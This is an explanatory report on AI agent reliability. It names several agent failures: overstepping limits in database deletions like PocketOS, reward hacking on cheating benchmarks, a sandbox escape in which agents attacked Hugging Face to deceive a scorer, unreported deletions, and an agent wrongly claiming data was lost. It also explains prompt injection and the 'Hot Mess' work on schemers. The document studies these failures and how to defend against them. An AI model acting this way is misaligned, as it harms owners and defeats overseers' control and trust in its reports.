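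METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole rather than just running automatic checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results and added tasks that call for judgement. In one of these, Newsroom America reports, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

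These last results may show a lack of ability more than a lack of reliability, because a model that never designs a useful test fails consistently.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability would make separate work on reliability unnecessary only if models became perfectly accurate. A model that got everything right would also be consistent, and it could truthfully claim 100% confidence every time. They add that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep devising harder tests as models improve. Without perfect accuracy, two models that are equally accurate can differ greatly in how safe they are to use.

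The reply is right that equally accurate agents can differ in consistency, but the possible difference shrinks well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent that averages 80% accuracy can have a consistency score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96. A highly accurate agent is therefore fairly consistent, even if nobody trained it to be.

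The point about harder tests is weaker still. Researchers need new tests because models master the old ones, but a shop handling refunds has the same job every year. Greater capability has made models more dependable on fixed jobs. On METR's software tasks, GPT-4, from March 2023, had an 80% horizon of 37 seconds, against about an hour for Opus 4.6 three years later. GPT-4 would usually have failed a ten-minute task that Opus 4.6 would usually complete. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates, although it has not measured them.

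But unreliability can persist as agents improve, because their owners usually give them longer and more varied work. Even a small error rate per step makes failure more likely in a longer job. An owner who always gives an agent the hardest work it can just about manage will always have an unreliable agent, however capable it becomes.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how severe the remaining failures are or what triggers them. An agent can score well on a test's standard wording and then make mistakes when a customer uses abbreviations. Agents have become better calibrated and break fewer rules, which suggests that developers can improve both. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for these improvements deliberately, though the companies keep their methods private. If so, greater capability alone might not have produced them.

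Two benchmarks are too few to settle the question, and with 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers connected each model to its tools in only one way per benchmark, and commercial products such as Claude Code might have done better. They used GPT-4o, an old model with its own faults, to judge rule-breaking. Errors in a benchmark can also look like errors by the agent. When the Princeton group compared the 26 verified tasks with the full set of 50, agents looked more accurate and much better calibrated on the verified ones, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong by a faulty answer key appears overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty tasks do not seem to explain that weakness. Some of the study's choices also make the agents look better than they would in practice. For example, the study turned randomness off, but developers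 often leave some on because it helps accuracy, and that would make results vary more.

### The distance to aviation

These scores are not directly comparable with aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, because most wrong answers are harmless and the scores count errors per question, not per hour. Comparing the kinds of evidence each field has is more useful.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Each model made 825 attempts at GAIA's questions in the basic test. A perfect score would have shown an error rate below about 1 in 275 if the attempts had been independent. Because they included repeated attempts at the same questions, the evidence would have been weaker. Demonstrating aviation's target in the same way would take three billion hours of flight, or about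 340,000 years, without a catastrophe.

Aircraft makers work out how each part can fail and how often, and they add backups so that no single fault should bring down the aircraft. Nobody can yet do the same for a general-purpose agent. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. To calculate that probability, engineers need to know what demands the system will face and in what conditions, but an agent on the open web may meet almost any page or request, and the software around it keeps changing. They also need to agree on what counts as failure. If an airline's AI agent changes the right booking for the right customer but skips the identity check, τ-bench's database test counts that as a success.

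## Do AI failures look like accidents or like the pursuit of a wrong goal?

An airline's AI agent might skip the identity check on one booking in fifty, for no reason anyone can find. Another might skip it whenever a customer is in a hurry, because its training rewarded quick service. The first failure looks like an accident and the second like the pursuit of a wrong goal, which is the kind of failure the classical argument is about. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much each kind contributes to language models' mistakes, and whether the mix changes as models improve and tasks get longer. Most of the work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

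### Splitting an error in two

The paper starts from a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, so it captures systematic error. Variance is the scatter of single answers around that average, so it captures inconsistent error. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a model many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead took a finished model and gave it the same question many times. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

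error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from the right answer. A model that always picks B gives (0, 1, 0, 0), which is off by 1 in two places, so its error is 2. Its average answer is also (0, 1, 0, 0), so all of the error is bias.

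Another model picks each of the four options equally often. Its error is 0 the quarter of the time it is right and 2 the rest of the time, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so its bias² is (¾)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75. Each answer it gives is as far from that average as the correct answer is, so its variance is also 0.75.

| Answers over many tries | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
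|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 50% |
| A 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 80% |
| A 97% of the time, the others 1% each | 0.0012 | 0.0588 | 0.06 | 98% |

The model in the last row has the highest error-incoherence even though it rarely makes a mistake, because the measure depends on the make-up of the errors and not on how many there are. On pass-or-fail tests, it equals the chance that a failure would become a pass on a second, independent try.

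(The table uses squared differences. For multiple-choice questions the paper's main results use a logarithmic version, but the patterns were the same.)

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. In SWE-bench, the remaining task, an agent tried to repair real software and automatic tests checked the repair. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

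The clearest result is that the models' errors were more inconsistent on questions where they wrote more working. Errors on SWE-bench also became more inconsistent as agents took more actions. On one safety question, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run.

Questions that need more reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared the shorter and longer halves of runs on the same question. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors in the longer half were much more inconsistent. By contrast, asking models to think for longer improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, made errors slightly more consistent. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign that a model is already having difficulty.

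A model can make more mistakes on harder tasks without its mistakes becoming less consistent. If it failed all the hardest tasks in the same way every time, it would have had an error-incoherence of zero on them. The link between harder tasks and incoherence was therefore worth testing, though some readers found it too obvious to need an experiment, since everyone makes more mistakes on hard tasks.

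The effect of model size was more mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. Some of the systematic errors on easy questions may come from mistakes in the answer key, because the calculations assume the key is correct and would count those mistakes as model bias.

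The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Of their experiments, this came closest to the competent optimizer in the classical argument. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger ones moved towards roughly the right point but still took erratic paths.

### From a hot mess to an industrial accident

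The idea behind the paper began with an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote the paper. He observed that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, still pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He saw no reason to assume that smarter machines would behave more consistently.

To test this, he recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four drew up a list of 60 entities, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, famous people and institutions. Five ranked the list by intelligence and six by coherence, roughly how well a single fixed goal would explain each one's behaviour; one person did two of these jobs. Nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the ones judged smarter were also judged less coherent.

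The survey measured opinions, and the six people who ranked coherence disagreed strongly. Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot study and suggested an alternative explanation for the results. A crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand fewer of the crow's reasons.

He also conceded that something can become less coherent and more effective at once. He treats effectiveness as capability multiplied by the share of that capability that serves a consistent aim. If capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 20%, effectiveness is still two and a half times what it was. This matters a good deal for the classical argument, which depends on an AI being effective but not on it being perfectly consistent.

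The essay and the paper both conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They give two reasons to expect such failures. First, a language model produces one step after another, and it takes a lot of training to make those steps serve a fixed goal. Second, small deviations build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions are impossible to undo.

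If they are right, the long secret plans in the classical argument are less likely, and accidents like those that worried Marcus matter relatively more. Sohl-Dickstein added, much as Carlsmith did, that such failures should at least be obvious throughout a system's development. That is too optimistic about rare errors, which tests can easily miss.

Industrial accidents can also come from systematic errors. The Therac-25 overdoses in Texas were accidents, yet repeating the same quick keystrokes reproduced the fault, which seemed random only to people who didn't know the trigger. Some of the variation in the multiple-choice tests may also have had hidden triggers, because the researchers changed the sample questions shown before each question between sets of runs.

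### The objections

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected first to the word "incoherent", which ordinarily describes someone who can't follow a plan but in the "Hot Mess" paper meant only that variance made up most of a model's error. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Variance would make up at least 99.9% of its error, but it would make so few errors that it might pursue a goal very competently, including a bad one. By the paper's definition, a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

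The researchers accepted part of this. The earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence" on its own, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". RobertM had called the headline claim about size basically false, and the blog post now describes the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. But one of the researchers maintained that RobertM's imaginary model would be safer than one with mostly systematic errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ from one run to the next. That should make a plan lasting many runs less likely, but it is less reassuring if a single run can do the damage.

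RobertM also complained that the paper more or less assumes away a deceptive schemer, meaning an AI that hides a bad goal. The reply was that a schemer fits the framework as a case of bias, since it would keep steering towards the same unwanted outcome. That is true in principle, but a schemer that behaved well in every test would make no errors there to classify. The experiment with small networks does not help much either, because those networks missed the lowest point through lack of skill. Their bias was quite different from that of a skilled system aiming somewhere else.

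Even the result about length has another possible explanation. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the four options, while a long chain could justify any of them. Longer reasoning would then go with more scattered answers no matter who did it, and the result would reflect the questions more than the models. Comparing long and short runs on the same question does not rule this out. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the mechanism.

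The biggest extrapolation is from these models, which were current in the summer of 2025, to far more capable ones. The researcher who replied to RobertM argued that trends measured in small models often extend to large ones and deserve more trust than thought experiments. Trends in overall error have extended a long way. But what matters here is how the mix of errors changes with model size, and that trend went in different directions on easy and hard questions, so it is hard to know which trend to extend.

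Another response to the paper was that "incoherence" lumps together three separate faults. Suppose the shoe shop's refund agent pays out $900 without asking a manager, though the shop requires approval above $200.

- The agent may have read the rule at the start of a long job and lost track of it. Repeating the rule just before the payment should then prevent the mistake.
- It may never have looked up the rule. Prompting it to check for missing information before it pays should help.
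- It may have had the rule in view and paid anyway, because its training gave the rule too little weight. Neither remedy would work, and the developer would have to train it differently.

The person who proposed this suggested trying the first two remedies on failed runs to see which fault was responsible. They gave no results, but expected the first fault to explain most of the inconsistency in long tasks. The three faults do not divide neatly into bias and variance, though. An agent that never looks up the rule will make the same mistake every time, which is a systematic error without a bad goal.

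### Agents that cheat

Hägele and colleagues do expect one kind of systematic error to persist. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. More capable models should close the first gap, and their variance should fall too. But a model that gets better at earning a badly chosen reward does not get closer to what people wanted. The researchers believe that badly chosen objectives were rarely a problem in their own tasks, so we can learn little from their results about how common the problem is elsewhere.

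Reward hacking is when an AI exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work properly. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

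| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it did not report the deletion.

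The figures are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

Here too, an average does not show whether a model behaves consistently. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average cheating rate of 62.8% could mean that it always cheats in about 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest, or that it has a 62.8% chance of cheating in each. Only the first pattern would be purely systematic in the statistical sense.

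Cheating also exposes a weakness in the statistical split, because variance shows that a behaviour is intermittent but not that it is aimless. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats at random in 0.8% of runs, its error-incoherence on a simple measure of "cheated or did not" is 99.2%, which makes it look like a hot mess. Yet when it does cheat, it may do so skilfully and for the same purpose each time.

Other tests have found the same behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability tests, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of text while following set rules. All five tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

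In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored the test. The agents were pursuing a badly chosen goal with some persistence.

Complaints from users suggest a different mix. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and one report can have several labels. People are more likely to notice a missing file than a test their agent has rigged, so the true share of reward hacking is probably higher.

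The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table are encouraging because they suggest that developers can train away much of this behaviour. But newer models do not always do better. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in November 2026, cheated in nearly a fifth of its runs.

### What each kind of error does

Systematic errors add up. If the shoe shop's agent overpays each of 10,000 refunds by $5, the shop loses $50,000. If each refund is $5 too high or $5 too low at random, the errors mostly cancel out and the shop's total is typically off by about $500, though some customers still get too little. Errors cancel only when they go both ways, so deleting one customer's order by mistake does not make up for deleting another's.

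Once somebody has noticed a systematic error, it is easier to reproduce, and so to repair, than an inconsistent one. Until then, it is also easier to exploit. A fraudster who discovers that the agent always pays when a customer mentions a broken heel can keep using the same story. An inconsistent agent would refuse some of those requests, but its developers would find it harder to learn why it accepted the others.

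The remedies differ as well. Combining several of a model's answers reduces inconsistent errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Each doubling of the group size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged.

When a model must choose between two answers, asking it several times and taking the majority answer helps only if it is right more often than not. Suppose it picks the right answer 70% of the time, independently on each try. A majority of three tries is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. But on a question where the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time, up from 70% for a single try, and a typical majority of about eight to three may persuade people to trust it. A different model would be a better check, provided it does not make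 the same mistakes.

Repeating a question is also much easier than repeating an action. A shop can collect eleven opinions on whether to pay a refund before it sends the money. But if an agent has already deleted the order database, running it ten more times won't restore the data.

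## What happens when an error-prone agent has broad permissions?

An agent can delete a shop's order database only if its login allows deletions. If the login can only read orders, the agent may still send the delete command by mistake, but the database will reject it. The error rate determines how often an agent attempts something destructive, and its permissions limit the damage each attempt can do.

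That limit is often far higher than the owner intended. The shoe shop wants its agent to refund returned shoes, and under a written rule the agent must ask a manager about anything above $200. But the agent's login to the payment system may allow refunds of any size on any order from the past ten years. The rule makes the model less likely to overpay, but the payment system doesn't enforce it and checks only the login. As long as the agent does what the shop intended, nobody has reason to notice that its login allows more.

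Damage also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions that agents built on the company's models took through tools. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions, and privacy rules kept staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

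Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the system that carries it out. Until April 2026, the hosting company Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but no time if a program sent the same command directly. One customer learned of this difference when an AI agent sent such a command.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its live database. Its founder published a long account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Railway replied with its own (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Both accounts are better sources than the press coverage, some of which mixed up the companies involved.

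1. **The task.** The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. **The obstacle.** Some login details did not match. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a block of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. **The credential.** To do so it needed a token, a long password that programs use. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.
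4. **The command.** The agent sent Railway a single request. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.
5. **The backups.** The recent backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.
6. **The damage.** The next day was a Saturday. People arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
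7. **The recovery.** By 27 April Railway had restored the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane, who had by then waited more than 30 hours.

The founder and the host disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds and says that PocketOS had the broadest, though he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that Railway kept backups only in the volume they were meant to protect, as its documentation suggested. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. In both accounts,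 PocketOS needed the token for a small job, but it could be used to destroy the company's business.

Railway confirms the token, the command and the immediate deletion. Crane is the only source for the nature of the task, the token's original purpose and the trouble at the rental counters.

Why the agent deleted the volume is harder to establish. When Crane asked, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model produces an explanation of its conduct in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be plausible and wrong, though many headlines called this one a confession. One of the rules it quoted did not strictly apply, because it banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent had deleted the volume without using git. A human engineer would still have understood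 what the rule was for. Crane concluded that written instructions only advise a model, and that the systems it connects to must enforce the rules.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts dangerous actions by cause: an agent may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, be misdirected by hostile text, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see the last in practice. PocketOS looks like a mixture of the first two, since the agent used a credential it had come across and probably mistook live storage for test storage. Anthropic's staff have had similar trouble. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, an agent failed to log in partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

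### Other deletions, and one doubtful case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that it could not restore the data. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, so he might have lost the records if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most of the other details come from Lemkin.

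A year later, a far more capable model made a similar error. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without asking. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, explains that the agent used a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a scratch database, which it wipes and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. The tool emptied all 22 tables and failed to rebuild two of them because the agent was working from outdated files.

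The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The story comes from the developer's Reddit post, so AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) rightly includes "reportedly" in its title.

People share the blame in some of these cases. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost years of course material when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live system. A setup mistake on his new laptop had led the software to treat real systems as duplicates. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's support staff helped him get the data back. Grigorev wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

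In October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to its server. But *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the programme director of the broadcaster, TV4, blamed the "human factor" and said that no AI agent had acted independently. His or her statement doesn't rule out that a person was using an AI tool, but it isn't evidence of that either. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again, and the premiere has moved to 2027, according to C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay*.

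The Swedish season is the biggest lasting loss of the five cases and has the weakest link to AI. In the other four, the owners recovered most or all of their data from copies the agent had not destroyed, though in two cases they needed the hosting company's help.

### Ten errors a day

News stories report deletions one at a time, so they give little idea of how many to expect. Suppose 10,000 companies each run an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million (a rate invented for this example) wrongly destroys something. Together the agents would take ten million actions a day and make ten destructive errors, or 3,650 a year. But the average company would wait 1,000 days for its first. After a year, about 69% of the companies would have seen no such error and would have good reason to think their agent was safe.

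Now suppose each of these errors deletes a company's live database, and half of the companies have a working backup. A deletion costs a company $1,000 if it can restore the data and $100,000 if it can't. The table compares four changes.

| | Live databases deleted per day | Lost for good per day | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 5 | $505,000 |
| A new model makes half as many errors | 5 | 2.5 | $252,500 |
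| Nine in ten agents lose the right to delete live data | 1 | 0.5 | $50,500 |
| 99% of companies have a working backup | 10 | 0.1 | $19,900 |
| Narrower rights and better backups together | 1 | 0.01 | $1,990 |

Backups save the most money here because each interruption costs little. If each one cost more than about $4,300, narrower rights would save more, because backups don't reduce the number of interruptions. Interruptions might well have cost PocketOS's customers more than that, since they had people waiting at the counter.

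Backups help only with lost data, and can't reverse a payment or undo the leak of a customer list. Limiting an agent's permissions can prevent such errors, because an agent without access to the payment system can't make a payment.

Of the changes in the table, halving the error rate reduces the daily cost the least, partly because it is the smallest change. A model that made a hundredth as many errors would cut the daily cost to $5,050, which is lower than the cost with either narrower rights or better backups alone. But a company would have to wait for someone else to build that model, while it can narrow an agent's rights in an afternoon by changing its login.

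### Agents that believe what they read

The calculation treats errors as accidents, but outsiders can also cause them on purpose. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the two. If a customer's email to the shoe shop contains what looks like an instruction from the shop, the agent may follow it, whereas a clerk would usually realise that customers can't give such instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it can also come through a web page or a shared document.

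An agent may be excellent at processing refunds and still be fooled in this way. Its normal error rate is then a poor measure of the danger, because an attacker will try for the most profitable action the agent's permissions allow, not a random one. The attacker may need to succeed only once, and can send the same message to thousands of agents.

Gullibility therefore makes some combinations of permissions worse than others. If one agent reads emails from strangers and also issues payments, a stranger might be able to trick it into sending them money. The shop could give the two jobs to separate agents and let the first pass on only an order number and a reason chosen from a fixed list. This would be less convenient, since the second agent could no longer read the customer's explanation.

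Newer models are much better at resisting such text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's mid-2026 models when an automatic check also reviewed their actions. Without the extra safeguards, the success rate was 0.09%. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review switched on, and 19.03% with full access and no review.

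Anthropic paid for the comparison with its rival. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Anthropic model, and they left out the safeguards built into both companies' browser extensions. So the ranking deserves some caution. The low rates are good news, but the problem would still not be negligible at scale. At a success rate of 0.09%, a message sent to 10,000 agents would misdirect about nine of them, and real attackers can try another approach when one fails.

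### The remedies and what they cost

Under an old engineering rule called least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its job requires. A token that could only manage web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's database. The drawback is mostly upkeep, because somebody has to work out what access each job needs and revise it whenever the job changes. Anthropic describes a similar drawback with sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can do little harm. Somebody has to set up each new ability, and anything that requires a network connection breaks the isolation.

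People choose broad access because it is easier. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Even owners who are careful about the access they grant have to consider what other credentials an agent might find, since nobody at PocketOS gave the agent that token.

Separate test environments let an agent make its mistakes on a copy. After the Lemkin incident, Replit began separating its customers' test and live databases automatically. But PocketOS already had a staging environment, and it did not help because the token worked in both environments. The separation has to cover credentials and storage, which makes the test environment more work to maintain. A copy also never behaves exactly like the original, and somebody eventually has to make the change on the live system.

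Requiring approval for irreversible actions lets a person check the most dangerous steps before the agent takes them. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% applied to an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, its owner would have to approve about eight of them, which seems manageable. Crane wants the confirmation to be something an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

The main drawback of having a person approve an agent's actions is the wait. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article written to promote Anthropic's product, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from ten at night until five in the morning and produced three finished pieces of code. It could not have done this if he had needed to be awake to approve its actions. Even so, Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous deletion commands. An engineer at Gusto,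 a software company, goes back to checking every step by hand when his agent touches live infrastructure.

An approver also has to recognise when an action is irreversible. The command that emptied the website's database in July 2026 is normally used only to compare things, so a busy person might have approved it. People who see many such requests also tend to stop reading them. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they make mistakes too. When Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

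Delaying an action avoids some of this, because nobody has to judge it in advance. Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those that programs request, and also delays the deletion of backups. This uses some storage, and anyone with a good reason to erase data at once has to wait. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within two days.

Independent backups are the last defence, and they must be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) shows how independent they may need to be. Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund that managed $124 billion. Copies in more than one region did not protect the fund against the deletion, but a backup with a different company saved its data. In May 2026 Google Cloud blocked an account belonging to Railway itself, which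 took Railway offline, and any Railway customer with no copy elsewhere presumably had to wait. A second supplier costs money, and staff have to practise restoring from its backup, or they may not discover that it is broken until they need it. Even a good backup lacks any changes made since the last copy.

### Is this only bad administration?

One could fairly object that these are ordinary administrative failures, blamed on AI because it is fashionable. Google's 2024 mistake did not involve AI, and most of the remedies above are older than language models.

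The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes that led to an outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, and the tool had an operator's permissions with no compulsory review by a colleague. Amazon blamed user error, saying that somebody had configured a role too broadly, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or without one. It added that the fault had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon then made peer review compulsory for access to live systems.

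The objection is largely right about causes. In nearly every case here, somebody had granted too much access, and better administration would have prevented most of the damage. But this hardly counts against Marcus, because giving an idiot the nuclear codes, as in his example, is also an administrative failure. He warned about the same excessive access that Amazon blames.

Agents also make bad administration more dangerous. PocketOS's token had too many permissions from the start, but it did no harm while it sat in a file. An ordinary script with the wrong login details would have stopped with an error, but the agent looked for another way in and found the token. Similarly, an old software fault in the Therac machines became deadly only after the manufacturer removed the hardware that had kept it from harming patients. Abdelwahab accepts part of this when he writes that agents are stretching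 the assumptions behind Railway's system. Its designers expected commands from engineers, who know why they are running them, or from programs that do the same thing every time.

Lists of incidents can't show whether agents cause more deletions than people would, because they don't count the uses that went well. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but people rarely post about an agent that does routine work correctly. The lists may also miss many failures, since a company that can quietly restore its data has little reason to tell anyone.

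Anthropic's figures on a million actions from ordinary use show how often agents did something irreversible, but not how often they were wrong to do it. Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% where the automatic check was on. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the share across all sessions is probably much lower. To compare agents fairly with people, we would also need to know how often engineers delete the wrong database by hand.

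## How do small errors spread through automated work, and why do reviewers miss them?

People usually notice a deleted database within hours, but a smaller mistake can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the shoe shop's agent misreads a delivery of 12 pairs of boots as 120. A second agent sees plenty of boots in stock and cancels the next order, and a third starts a sale to clear them. The shop runs out of boots even though both later agents did their jobs correctly. This is a cascade, in which one mistake becomes the input to later steps and causes more mistakes.

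### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a job takes 100 steps. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the job, the agent has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing it correctly. A reviewer who corrects mistakes improves those odds, but how much depends on what the reviewer misses.

| | Errors left per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Longest job completed half the time |
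|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Checker shares the agent's blind spots and catches half | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| Checker catches 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| Two independent checkers each catch 90% | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

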